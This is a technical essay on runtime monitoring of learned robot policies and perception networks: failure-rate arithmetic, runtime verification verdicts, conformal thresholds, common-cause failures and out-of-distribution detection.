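Some developers think that splitting control between separate controllers itself causes failures. Lifting an object changes a humanoid's balance, and taking a step changes what it can reach. The company Figure argues that this makes separate controllers for walking and handling objects, with rules for switching between them, slow and brittle. In its Helix 02 system, the learned controller System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

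Another advantage is that the layers can be trained together. In Figure's original Helix, the training signal passes from System 1 back into System 2, so System 2 can learn to supply what System 1 needs. A fixed format such as speed and turning rate may omit useful information, such as that an object is fragile. Black, Galliker and Levine write that splitting a model limits the size of its fast part and requires its own training recipe.

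The evidence for these benefits is limited so far. Figure has published demonstrations but no comparison between System 0 and the code it replaced. Helix 02 is also less of a single model than the company's description suggests, because it has three parts that run at different rates and Figure trained System 0 entirely in simulation.

Grover and colleagues point out that a single model would put sensing, reasoning and control on one path, so a delay in any of them would hold up the motors. Faster models weaken this objection. The survey cites OneDP, which compresses a diffusion policy into a single round and raises its speed from about 1.5 to more than 60 cycles a second on edge hardware. That may be enough for an arm bolted to a table, because its motor controllers hold it steady between commands. At that speed, the lean of the humanoid in the pendulum example would grow by about 6 per cent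 per cycle, which is manageable as long as no cycle is very late.

Safety is a stronger reason to keep the layers apart. Engineers can review CogRun's conventional controller and derive its limits from the robot's mechanics. They cannot do the same with the 10 million learned parameters of System 0, even if it balances better than the old code. A robot with a learned fast layer therefore still needs simple code between the network and the motors to limit each command's age, speed and force. That code can stop a late or excessive command, but it will let through one that is on time and within the limits but moves the robot towards the wrong object.

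## What a runtime monitor can decide

Dealing with a command that is within its limits but wrong is the job of the runtime monitor and the fallback controller. The argument that they make an unreliable policy safe rests on five premises:

1. The failure leaves a trace in the data that the monitor receives.
2. The monitor recognises the trace, and developers know its error rate in the place where the robot works.
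3. The alarm comes early enough to act on.
4. The fallback controller can keep the robot safe from the state it has reached by then.
5. No single cause disables the policy, the monitor and the fallback together.

All five conditions must hold for the same failure. For example, a monitor may detect that a cup is slipping but raise the alarm only as the cup hits the floor, which is too late to keep it from breaking.

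### From alarms to failures per hour

Let λ be the rate at which the policy fails in ways that would hurt somebody if nothing intervened, and c the share of these failures that the robot catches and handles. Dangerous failures then occur at a rate of λ × (1 − c). If λ is one in ten hours and c is 90 per cent, a dangerous failure still occurs once in a hundred hours. To stay below the PL d limit of one in a million hours with the same policy, c would have to exceed 99.999 per cent.

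The formula has the same form as that for diagnostic coverage, but c is harder to raise because detection alone isn't enough. Suppose 95 per cent of failures leave a trace, the monitor detects 95 per cent of those, 95 per cent of the resulting alarms come in time, and the fallback then works in 95 per cent of cases. Multiplying the four gives a c of 81 per cent, or one dangerous failure in 54 hours. For a c of 90 per cent, each of the four would have to reach 97.4 per cent.

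Multiplying the shares is valid only if developers measure each one on the failures that got through the previous step. A fallback may work 95 per cent of the time when engineers test it from a standstill, but less often from the awkward positions in which real alarms occur.

How soon an alarm must come depends on the robot's motion. A delivery cart that moves at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.56 metres to stop. If a person is standing 3 metres ahead, the monitor must raise the alarm and the brakes must engage within 1.6 seconds. An alarm after 1.7 seconds counts as a missed failure in calculating c, even if the monitor's developer counts it as a detection.

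Current monitors for learned policies are far from 99.999 per cent. The monitor in *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal values of the VLA model π0.5 to estimate how far a task has progressed, and raises an alarm when progress falls behind. In simulation, it caught 64 per cent of failed runs by the end but only 19 per cent by the halfway point, with false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs. The failures were unsuccessful simulated tasks rather than accidents, so these shares are only a rough guide to c. Even if every alarm led to a rescue, more than a third of the failures would remain.

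### What a finite record can settle

A monitor has to reach its verdict while the robot is still running, using only a record of what has happened so far. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) explain in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that some records settle a question for good and others leave it open. Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), therefore give a monitor three possible verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. Bollig credits Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart with developing this approach.

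If an arm must never move faster than 1.5 metres per second, a single reading of 1.6 proves a violation, whatever happens later. But no record of past speeds can prove that the arm will keep to the limit, because it may speed up in the next second. If a cup must eventually reach the shelf, the monitor can confirm success when the cup arrives, but it can never prove failure, because the robot might still deliver the cup later.

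In computer science, a safety property requires that something never happens, whether or not it is dangerous, and a liveness property requires that something eventually happens. In 1985 Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every condition on a single run is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Carry the cup to the shelf without spilling" combines never spilling with eventually arriving.

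| Condition | Can a finite record prove a violation? | Can it prove fulfilment? |
|---|---|---|
| The arm never exceeds 1.5 m/s | yes | no |
| The cup eventually reaches the shelf | no | yes |
| The gripper holds the cup until it is on the shelf | yes, if the cup falls first | yes |
| The robot keeps returning to its charger forever | no | no |

In the third case, the monitor never reaches a verdict if the robot freezes with the cup in its hand. In the last case, no monitor can ever reach a verdict, because after any number of visits the robot may or may not return. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives a similar example, a drone that must arrive at a destination and leave it infinitely often.

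A time limit solves this problem. "The cup is on the shelf within 30 seconds" is a "never" condition, since the robot must never reach 30 seconds without having delivered the cup. However, the alarm comes only when the time runs out, so if the arm jams after 4 seconds, the alarm comes 26 seconds later. A 15-second limit would shorten the wait but also interrupt slow runs that would have succeeded.

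These monitors need very little computing power. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes them as state machines that stay in the true or false state once they reach it. A monitor for the cup needs a timer and three states (waiting, delivered and too late), which fit easily on a microcontroller. As with other simple safety checks, the weak point is the input, because the monitor may depend on a neural network to detect whether the cup is on the shelf.

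### Failures that leave no trace

So far the monitor has had access to everything the condition mentions. Bollig also considers errors hidden from the monitor. In his examples, the monitor receives one reading per step, and the error itself does not appear in the readings.

In one system, a warning reading appears two steps after the error and continues forever, so the monitor detects every error within two steps. In another, the readings stay normal forever after the error, so no monitor can distinguish runs with the error from runs without it, however much computing power it has. In a third, the warning always appears eventually, but any number of normal readings may come first. A monitor can therefore detect every error in this system, but it cannot guarantee detection by any fixed deadline.

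Robots can have all of these problems. If a kitchen robot takes salt instead of sugar from one of two identical jars, its camera images and grip forces may be the same as if it had taken the sugar. Detecting the mistake would then require another sensor, such as a barcode reader, rather than a better algorithm. A worn gripper pad is more like Bollig's third system, because it may hold light cups for weeks and slip only when the robot picks up a heavy one.

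When a monitor misses a failure, it can be difficult to tell whether the failure left no trace in the policy's internal values or the monitor misread them. When Bhardwaj and colleagues had a real robot arm pour coffee beans, their monitor scored 0.26 at separating failed moments from normal ones, where 0.5 is guessing. They suggest that spilled beans take up so little of the image that the internal values hardly change. But versions of the monitor trained without the pouring task scored 0.84 on it. Neither figure is precise, because there were only 20 pouring runs, but the second suggests that the failures did affect the internal values.

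### Unusual, wrong or dangerous

Monitors for learned models check for at least three different conditions: an unusual input, a wrong output, and a dangerous situation. Any of these can occur without the other two.

- **Only unusual:** Somebody has laid a brightly patterned tablecloth unlike anything in the training images. The robot picks up the cup correctly, and nobody is nearby.
- **Only wrong:** In a familiar, well-lit kitchen, the robot mistakes a mug for a bowl and puts it on the wrong shelf.
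- **Only dangerous:** A child steps out 40 centimetres in front of the delivery cart. The training data contain many such scenes, the detector finds the child at once, and the policy brakes as hard as it can. The cart needs 56 centimetres to stop.

An out-of-distribution detector checks only whether an input is unusual, not whether the policy's output is wrong. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 images are unusual, and that the policy gets 20 per cent of those wrong and 2 per cent of the ordinary ones. That makes 100 wrong outputs on unusual images and 190 on ordinary images. Even a perfect detector of unusual images would miss those 190, about two thirds of all the wrong outputs, and 400 of its 500 alarms would be for images the policy got right.

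A check on distance and speed is closer to what safety requires than a check for unusual inputs, because it detects danger whether or not the policy caused it. But danger often becomes measurable only shortly before an accident, while an unusual image may appear minutes earlier. Warnings about unusual inputs can therefore be useful for slowing the robot down, even if they are too frequent for the robot to stop each time.

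In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose monitoring every assumption behind a system's safety proof, but counting a violation only when it could matter at that moment. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The mathematical proof of its safety assumes, for instance, that the obstacle detector misses nothing and measures distance to within a known error. A violated assumption removes the guarantee but doesn't necessarily put the vehicle in danger. When the detector reports no obstacle, for example, the controller doesn't use the measured distance, so an error in it has no effect.

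Such monitors can only estimate the probability that the measurement error is within bounds, because the vehicle has access only to the measured distance, not the true one. Ruchkin and colleagues present the idea in a position paper, without test results.

### Alarms per hour

Most monitors of learned models produce a score, such as how unusual an image is, and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also causes more false alarms. A false alarm rate means little unless it is given per frame, per hour or in some other unit. At 10 frames a second, a monitor checks 36,000 frames an hour, so a false alarm rate of 1 per cent per frame produces 360 false alarms an hour. The rate would have to be about 3.5 per million frames to produce one false alarm per eight-hour shift.

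Developers can require several alarms in a row before the robot reacts. This reduces false alarms, but successive images are nearly identical, so a reflection that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause it in the next ones too. Three false alarms in a row therefore occur much more often than once in 28 hours, which would be the rate if false alarms were independent from frame to frame. Waiting for two more frames also adds 0.2 seconds, during which a person can walk 32 centimetres.

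False-alarm rates per run sound more manageable but can also be misleading. If a task takes 30 seconds and nearly all runs succeed, a false alarm in 5 per cent of successful runs means about six an hour. When failures are rare, most alarms may be false even with a fairly good monitor. Suppose a policy fails in 2 per cent of its runs and its monitor performs as well as that of Bhardwaj and colleagues did in simulation. In 1,000 runs, the monitor would catch about 13 of the 20 failures and raise 49 false alarms, so about four out of five alarms would be false. The team's test does not show this effect because half of its runs were failures.

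False alarms can also be dangerous. If there are f false alarms an hour and each has a probability q of causing an accident, the total rate of dangerous failures becomes λ × (1 − c) + f × q. Suppose a humanoid has to stop abruptly after each alarm, and one stop in 10,000 makes it fall on somebody. Six false alarms an hour would then cause an accident about every 1,700 hours, even if the policy never failed. An operator who tires of the interruptions may also switch the monitor off, which reduces c to zero.

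### A threshold from fifty successful runs

Conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold from calibration data so that a stated error rate holds for new data of the same kind. To limit false alarms to a share α of successful runs, a developer proceeds as follows:

1. Record n successful runs and note the highest score in each, because a single frame above the threshold is enough to trigger an alarm.
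2. Sort the n highest scores from smallest to largest.
3. Use the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

This formula follows from a counting argument. If the next successful run is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the scores are sorted together. The run triggers a false alarm if that score is above the threshold, in one of the top n + 1 − k places. The probability of a false alarm is therefore (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is at most α if k is at least (n + 1) × (1 − α).

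With 50 runs and a 5 per cent limit on false alarms, 51 × 0.95 is 48.45, which rounds up to 49, so the threshold is the 49th-lowest score, or the second-highest. The probability of a false alarm is then 2/51, or 3.9 per cent. The third-highest score would give 3/51, or 5.9 per cent, which is over the limit.

The method works for any score, without assumptions about how the scores are distributed. A 5 per cent false-alarm rate requires only 19 successful runs for calibration, but much lower rates require many more. At 120 runs an hour, one false alarm per 1,000 hours means one in 120,000 runs, which requires 119,999 successful runs, or about 1,000 hours of operation.

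The stated rate is also an average over the sets of 50 runs that the developer might have recorded. For a particular set, there is a 28 per cent chance that the actual false alarm rate is above 5 per cent and a 3 per cent chance that it is above 10 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident of staying below 5 per cent, a developer needs at least 59 runs and must use the highest score as the threshold.

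A more serious limitation is that the calculation includes no failed runs, so it bounds the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed failures. A monitor that gave each run a random score would meet the guarantee, but it would catch only about 4 per cent of failures, the same as its false alarm rate. A conformal guarantee therefore does not show how much safer a monitor makes the robot.

To estimate how often a monitor misses failures, developers need recorded failures that resemble future ones. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it catches at least 99.999 per cent of failures, they would need to test it on about 300,000 recorded failures without a single miss. Developers can produce many failures in simulation, but they then have to show that these resemble real failures in the data the monitor receives.

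### When new runs stop resembling the old ones

The counting argument requires the new run to be equally likely to rank anywhere among the recorded ones, a condition called exchangeability. Frames within a run do not meet this condition because each action changes the next image the policy receives. A small mistake can move the hand slightly away from the positions in the training data, which makes another mistake more likely. Fifty runs of 300 frames each therefore provide 50 highest scores for calibration, one per run, not 15,000 independent scores.

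The same feedback makes human demonstrations unsuitable as calibration runs. A person guiding the arm corrects the robot's hand as soon as it drifts, whereas the policy may let it drift for a while and still succeed. The policy's successful runs can then score higher than the demonstrations, in which case a threshold set from the demonstrations causes more false alarms than promised. Bhardwaj and colleagues write that the runs used to judge a monitor should ideally come from the policy's own operation. Their tests on the real arm used such runs, but the monitor's training data came from the recordings used to train the policy.

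If the robot slows down or tries again after an alarm, the rest of the run differs from the calibration runs, which ran without interventions. The stated rate therefore applies only to the first alarm in a run.

Moving the robot to a new site can shift all the scores. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the threshold gives 5 per cent false alarms in the laboratory. If brighter lighting in a customer's kitchen raises every score by half a standard deviation, the false alarm rate rises to about 13 per cent. A shift of a full standard deviation raises it to about 26 per cent. Changing the camera, retraining the policy or quantizing it can have similar effects.

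A shift towards lower scores is harder to notice. False alarms become rarer, which looks like an improvement, but more failures also score below the threshold and are missed. Operators complain about false alarms, but they may not notice a missed failure until it causes damage.

The obvious remedy is to recalibrate the monitor at each site and after each policy change. For a 5 per cent error rate, this takes at least 19 successful runs, and somebody has to confirm that each one succeeded. The monitor's error rate is unknown during those runs, so the robot needs another form of protection, such as a person with an emergency stop.

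### One camera, one backbone, one chip

Suppose a policy fails once in ten hours, and tests show that its monitor misses 1 per cent of failures. If the fallback always works, the robot should fail dangerously once in 1,000 hours. But suppose the tests left out a fogged lens, which causes a tenth of the policy's failures in use and prevents the monitor from detecting them. The monitor then misses that tenth plus 1 per cent of the rest, and the robot fails dangerously once in 92 hours. Even if the monitor caught every other failure, the robot would still fail dangerously once in 100 hours.

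A shared camera is probably the most common weakness of this kind. Ruchkin and colleagues point out that one blurry sonar image can make a detector miss an obstacle and make its distance estimate meaningless. Comparing the two results would not reliably reveal the problem, because both come from the same image. They suggest that assumptions about the vehicle's two sonars are often independent, but murky water could blur both.

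A monitor that shares the policy's backbone, the large network that processes images and instructions, needs much less computing of its own. The monitor of Bhardwaj and colleagues uses values that π0.5 has already calculated, and takes only 0.026 milliseconds on a workstation GPU. A separate 4-billion-parameter model that judges progress from video took 550 milliseconds on the same GPU, and would be hard to fit alongside a policy on edge hardware. But if the backbone confuses two objects, the monitor's input contains the same error, so the robot may appear to be making good progress while it puts the wrong bottle on the table.

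When the policy and the monitor share a chip, one problem can delay or stop both. If heat slows the processor, the policy's outputs and the monitor's alarms arrive late. A crash may stop the monitor completely, and a controller that treats a missing signal as "no alarm" will then keep operating. The monitor therefore needs a watchdog timer as much as the policy does.

Programs developed separately may still fail together, so separate development does not guarantee independence either. In a 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The average program failed on 0.07 per cent of them, and six never failed.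 At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independence would predict 127. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Some programmers working independently made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Some parts of a problem seem to be hard for everyone. For example, a policy and a separately trained monitor can both miss a glass door because glass is hard to see in any camera image.

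Algirdas Avižienis, whose definitions of fault, error and failure are now standard, and several of his former students disputed the result, blaming it on casual methods, inadequate testing and the small scale of the problem. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. They added that the critics had not tested for independence, while a group led by NASA had tested 20 other programs and also rejected independence. That is one side's account, but the critics needed evidence that a stricter process would remove shared mistakes, and a count of faults was not enough to show this.

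Knight and Leveson also insisted that they had never called redundancy useless. When three of their programs voted, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, trios would have failed on about one input per million if the failures were independent. The real trios failed roughly 40 times as often.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 predicted. Using different agents or programming languages did not remove the overlap. The main cause was that many of the programs used the same geometrical shortcut, which gives the wrong circle around some sets of three points.

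Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues regard as strong evidence for the method. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times. More than two thirds of the trios never failed, but this is less encouraging because most of those contained at least two programs that never failed by themselves, so the majority was always correct. Voting eliminated the mistakes that only one program made, but when two of the three shared the geometrical mistake, they outvoted the correct program.

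Unlike these programs, a monitor doesn't have to do the policy's job. It can use another sensor and answer a simpler question, such as whether anything is within a metre of the arm. A laser scanner that measures distance won't share a camera's trouble with dim light, although both may fail on glass. The experiments therefore don't show how strongly a particular policy and monitor fail together, but they do show that developers should measure this on actual policy failures instead of multiplying two separately measured error rates.

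Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers look for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them, rather than leaving diversity to chance. For a robot, this means listing every sensor, power supply, processor, network and training set that the policy, monitor and fallback share. Engineers can test many of these directly. For example, covering the camera lens while the robot moves slowly in an empty room shows within seconds whether the monitor raises an alarm and whether the fallback can stop the robot without the camera.

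## Monitors for learned perception

A monitor can easily detect a covered lens because the cover changes every pixel. A person detector's failure to spot one pedestrian in an ordinary image is much harder to notice, and more dangerous if the robot relies on the detector to keep people safe.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) sorts perception monitors by where they get their information. An internal monitor is part of the network, which learns to output a measure of trust with each answer. An external monitor is a separate component that examines the network's input, intermediate values or output, or the readings of another sensor. External monitors are easier to add to a finished network because the network doesn't need retraining. The paper doesn't name a best method, because published results conflict and several methods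 that did well in their original papers did poorly in a later comparison.

### Confidence scores

A classifier calculates a raw score z for each class. The softmax formula, pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σe^(zⱼ), turns these scores into confidences that add up to one, and a basic monitor raises an alarm if the highest confidence is too low. If the only classes are "floor" and "person", with raw scores of 6 and 1, "floor" gets a confidence of 0.993.

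Softmax uses only the differences between scores, so raw scores of 16 and 11 give the same 0.993 as scores of 6 and 1. The energy score, in its simplest form the logarithm of Σe^(zⱼ), also reflects how large the scores are. It is 6.01 for scores of 6 and 1, and 16.01 for 16 and 11. Unusual images often produce low raw scores for every class, so a low energy score can reveal them.

Both scores require almost no extra computation, because the network has already calculated the values they use. Their weakness is that networks are often confident when they are wrong. Ferreira and colleagues write that such scores show promise for spotting unusual inputs but seem to do worse at finding errors.

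Object detectors attach confidence scores only to the boxes they draw, so a monitor has no score to check for a person the detector misses. The monitor can also examine weak candidates that the detector discarded, but a person whom the network classifies as background may score no higher than an empty wall.

### Distance from the training images

Other monitors measure how much a new image differs from the training images. Most compare features, the numbers that a network's intermediate layers calculate from an image. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much each feature normally varies:

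d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new image's list of features, μ is the average list and Σ is a matrix describing how the features vary together. If the features are independent, a value 3 units above average adds 9 to d² when the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.09 when it is 10. The nearest-neighbour method instead stores the features of many training images and measures the new image's distance to, for example, the fifth closest. A box monitor needs less memory and computation because it stores only the lowest and highest value of each feature and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside that range.

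A monitor can also check the input image itself. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, put three monitors in series around a small network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and tilt are within the planned approach. The second measures the image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training set. The third, a box monitor, checks the network's features after it has run. If each of the four image limits excludes 1 per cent of ordinary images, together they may exclude up to 4 per cent.

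The first check matters because training data may not match the conditions developers intend the system for. Only about 64 per cent of the images in the original training set were within the planned approach, and the team removed the rest before training.

Reconstruction error requires a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. The score is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt images. An autoencoder trained on clear images usually rebuilds foggy ones badly, but errors on small objects barely change the average. A distant person 20 pixels wide and 50 high covers about a quarter of a per cent of a 640-by-640 image. Even if the error there is ten times the normal level, the average rises by only about 2 per cent. Ferreira and colleagues add that an autoencoder may learn different features from the network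 it monitors, so an image that is hard for one may be easy for the other.

### Ensembles and dropout sampling

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately for the same task. The monitor raises an alarm when their outputs disagree. Suppose five networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 that a shape is a person. These outputs disagree about what the shape is, and their average is 0.6. The average would be the same if all five networks had given 0.6, but then the outputs would consistently indicate that the shape is ambiguous.

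Mutual information distinguishes the two cases. It is the uncertainty of the average probability minus the average uncertainty of the individual probabilities, where the uncertainty of a probability p is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The difference is 0.97 − 0.52 = 0.45 bits in the first case and zero in the second.

Dropout sampling imitates an ensemble with a single network. The computer processes the same image several times, randomly switching off some of the network's units each time. This needs memory for only one network, but it takes several full passes unless developers limit dropout to the last few layers.

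*Run-Time Performance Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) cites a comparison in which ensembles performed well on image classification, and simulated driving tests in which mutual information was a promising warning of a coming crash. But an ensemble can't reveal errors that all its members share. Networks trained on the same images may all overlook a person in dark clothing, just as separately written programs can fail on the same input.

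### Evidence from many frames

A hundred slightly odd frames in a row suggest that conditions have changed, even though a single one may mean nothing. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) contrasts a sudden lighting failure in a warehouse with the slow growth of plants around a farm robot, and recommends monitoring over different lengths of time.

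A martingale test adds up weak evidence of this kind. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on every frame that conditions have changed:

1. Give the frame a score for how unusual it is, such as its feature distance.
2. Calculate p, the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high.
3. Multiply the gambler's money by 0.5/√p.
4. Raise an alarm if the money reaches a limit C.

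If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the average multiplier is 1. The probability that the money ever reaches C is then at most 1/C. With C = 1,000, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.1 per cent, however long the robot runs. If the lights fail and p drops to 0.04, each frame multiplies the money by 2.5, and the alarm comes after 8 frames.

The delay can be much longer if the robot has worked normally for a while, because the money typically shrinks by about 18 per cent per ordinary frame. After 1,000 ordinary frames, the alarm would need about 220 unusual frames to trigger, or 22 seconds at 10 frames a second. Developers can avoid this by resetting the money to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but this weakens the guarantee to an average of at least C frames before a false alarm. To average no more than one false alarm per eight-hour shift,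 C must be 288,000, and the test would then detect the lighting failure after 14 frames.

Both guarantees assume that ordinary frames are exchangeable, but successive video frames are not. A robot parked in front of a dark corner may produce a long series of low p-values and a false alarm. The test is designed to detect a change in conditions, so it won't detect a single missed pedestrian.

### Agreement with other frames and sensors

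Consistency checks compare the detector's output with something else the robot has measured. At 10 frames a second, a walking person moves only about 16 centimetres between frames, so if the detector finds somebody in one frame and nobody nearby in the next, it has probably missed them, unless something now hides them. This check can't catch a person the detector never found.

With two cameras side by side, a monitor can also compare the two images. An object at distance Z shifts by fB/Z pixels between them, where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the cameras. With f = 600 and B = 12 centimetres, a person 3 metres away should appear 24 pixels further left in the right-hand image. Rahman and colleagues describe a system that uses this shift and tracking over time to find objects that the detector missed in one view. However, if the same detector processes both images,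 it may miss the person in both.

Size is a third clue. With the same camera, a person 1.7 metres tall should be 340 pixels high at 3 metres. A detected "person" only 100 pixels high at that distance would be 50 centimetres tall. It could be a doll or a crawling child, so the robot should slow down rather than ignore the detection.

Sensors that measure distance directly, such as laser scanners, are the most useful check on a camera network for avoiding collisions. If a scanner measures a solid surface 1.5 metres ahead where the network reports empty floor, one of them is wrong. The scanner doesn't have to recognise the object, so the check can work even if the network's training images included nothing similar. Ferreira and colleagues consider such checks very powerful for geometric tasks, but of little use for telling one kind of object from another. They also warn that a car that stopped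 for everything its laser sensed would be too cautious. Such caution is less of a problem for an indoor robot moving at walking speed.

The sensors have to be well aligned. An error of one degree shifts the measured position of an object 3 metres away by 5 centimetres, so the comparison needs some tolerance.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Monitors can find unusual inputs by measuring feature distances or reconstruction errors, and martingale tests usually rely on such scores. Researchers disagree about how well finding unusual inputs substitutes for finding wrong outputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches.

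The experiments used three collections of small images and two network designs. The researchers combined each collection with nine kinds of unusual images. Three kinds contained classes the network had not learned, three had altered brightness, blur or coarse pixels, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes meant to fool the network. The researchers knew which images were unusual, so they could simulate a detector that identified them perfectly. On new classes, this detector caught a median of less than 93 per cent of the network's errors. It caught fewer on altered images and attacks, where many of its alarms were for images the network had classified correctly.

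These shares depend on how common unusual images are in the test. One network classified 93.7 per cent of ordinary images correctly, but only 55.2 per cent of images brightened by a factor of three. If half of all images are brightened, a perfect detector of brightened images catches 88 per cent of the errors. If only one image in 100 is brightened, the detector catches 7 per cent, because nearly all the errors occur on ordinary images. A robot that works mostly in familiar rooms is closer to the second case.

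Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, and the ranking changed when they counted errors instead of unusual images. A box monitor caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at finding unusual images. When misclassified training images were excluded from the recorded ranges, a simple version of the box monitor caught 77 per cent of errors, up from 75, and the share of alarms that were correct changed little.

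Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested monitors on missed people, the failure that matters most for safety. They ran the detector YOLOv8 on 2,693 photographs containing 10,777 people, and counted a photograph as unsafe if the detector missed anybody. Each monitor could reject photographs, using a threshold intended to reject 5 per cent of the safe ones. The table shows the percentage of people that YOLOv8 detected in the photographs each monitor accepted. The last column is the average for six kinds of unusual image, including sketches, paintings and bad weather.

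| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow and fog | Six unusual kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 66.1 | 29.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| ViM | 65.5 | 67.3 | 32.4 |
| GRAM | 65.4 | 67.8 | 29.8 |
| KGFP | 84.5 | 71.4 | 34.2 |

The nearest-neighbour method, ViM and GRAM are novelty scores based on the detector's features. On ordinary photographs, they were barely better than guessing at separating safe images from unsafe ones, with results of 0.53 to 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5. Novelty scores did somewhat better for robot actions in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026). In one comparison, five of them separated failed from successful runs of π0.5 with a balanced accuracy of 0.54 to 0.70, and on a real robot the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.78 on familiar kitchen tasks.

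KGFP, Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor, scored 0.93 because it learned from the detector's failures. It passes each photograph through a second network, DINO, which learned general visual features from unlabelled images. KGFP learns to give the two networks' features similar directions when the detector has found everyone, and different directions when it has missed somebody. Comparing directions probably matters less than the information being compared, because an ordinary classifier used in place of the comparison reached 83.7 per cent. A classifier that used only DINO's features reached 69.1 per cent.

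Even with KGFP, the detector missed 15.5 per cent of the people in the accepted photographs. A robot would also still need a way to handle the rejected ones. The paper's conclusion gives the figure for unusual images as 85 per cent too, but the detailed results give 34.2 per cent.

Novelty scores also do best on unusual images. On sketches, ViM reached 34.1 per cent and KGFP only 29.5. Zimmermann and colleagues explain that novelty and errors tend to occur together in very unfamiliar styles, which is a good reason to keep novelty alarms. In the brightness example, the network was wrong on 6.3 per cent of ordinary images and 62.1 per cent of the most strongly brightened ones, so an error is about ten times as likely after an alarm for one of these brightened images as on an ordinary image. Novelty monitors also do not need recorded failures, so they can react to problems developers have not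 foreseen.

Another proposal targets cases in which the image looks valid and the network is confident but wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) suggests checking whether the internal features the network relies on are present, and discarding its answer if they are not. Developers must first identify those features.

### Limits on learning what is unusual

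Developers have examples of ordinary images, but usually none of the unusual ones the robot will meet. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when ordinary examples are enough to learn to detect unusual ones. They call detection learnable if an algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest possible as the number of examples grows. This must hold for every combination of ordinary and unusual data in a stated collection.

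Detection of unusual inputs is learnable only if the lowest possible error on a mixture of ordinary and unusual inputs equals (1 − α) times the lowest error on ordinary inputs alone, plus α times the lowest error on unusual inputs alone, where α is the share of unusual inputs. This condition fails, and detection is not learnable, when the same dim image can come from an ordinary evening or from a failing camera. A rule that accepts everything makes no errors on ordinary inputs alone, and a rule that rejects everything makes none on unusual inputs alone, so the weighted sum is zero. But no single rule can be right about the dim image in both situations, so the lowest error on the mixture is above zero.

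Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable even without such overlap, because a finite set of examples does not determine exactly where the ordinary region ends. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the results to detectors judged by how well their scores rank ordinary inputs above unusual ones, so choosing a better threshold does not remove the problem. They advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere, but show that detection is learnable when unusual images clearly differ in content and style.

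*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives a more hopeful answer for data in which every unusual input is more than a distance τ from every ordinary one. A detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example will then never accept an unusual input, and it will reject fewer ordinary ones as training examples accumulate. But it may need an enormous number of examples. With only ten measurements, each divided into ten steps, there are ten billion combinations to cover in the worst case.

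A covered lens probably creates such a gap, but a pedestrian in unfamiliar clothing may not. Even where detection is learnable, the theorems guarantee only the detection of unusual inputs, not of errors on ordinary images.

### Cost on small computers

Ferreira and colleagues discuss in general terms the computing resources these methods need, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave the latency of KGFP to future work. The table gives estimates for a detector with 1,280 features per image, which is the number in the person test if the monitor averages each feature over the image. The nearest-neighbour row is for a monitor that stores all 64,115 photographs available for training.

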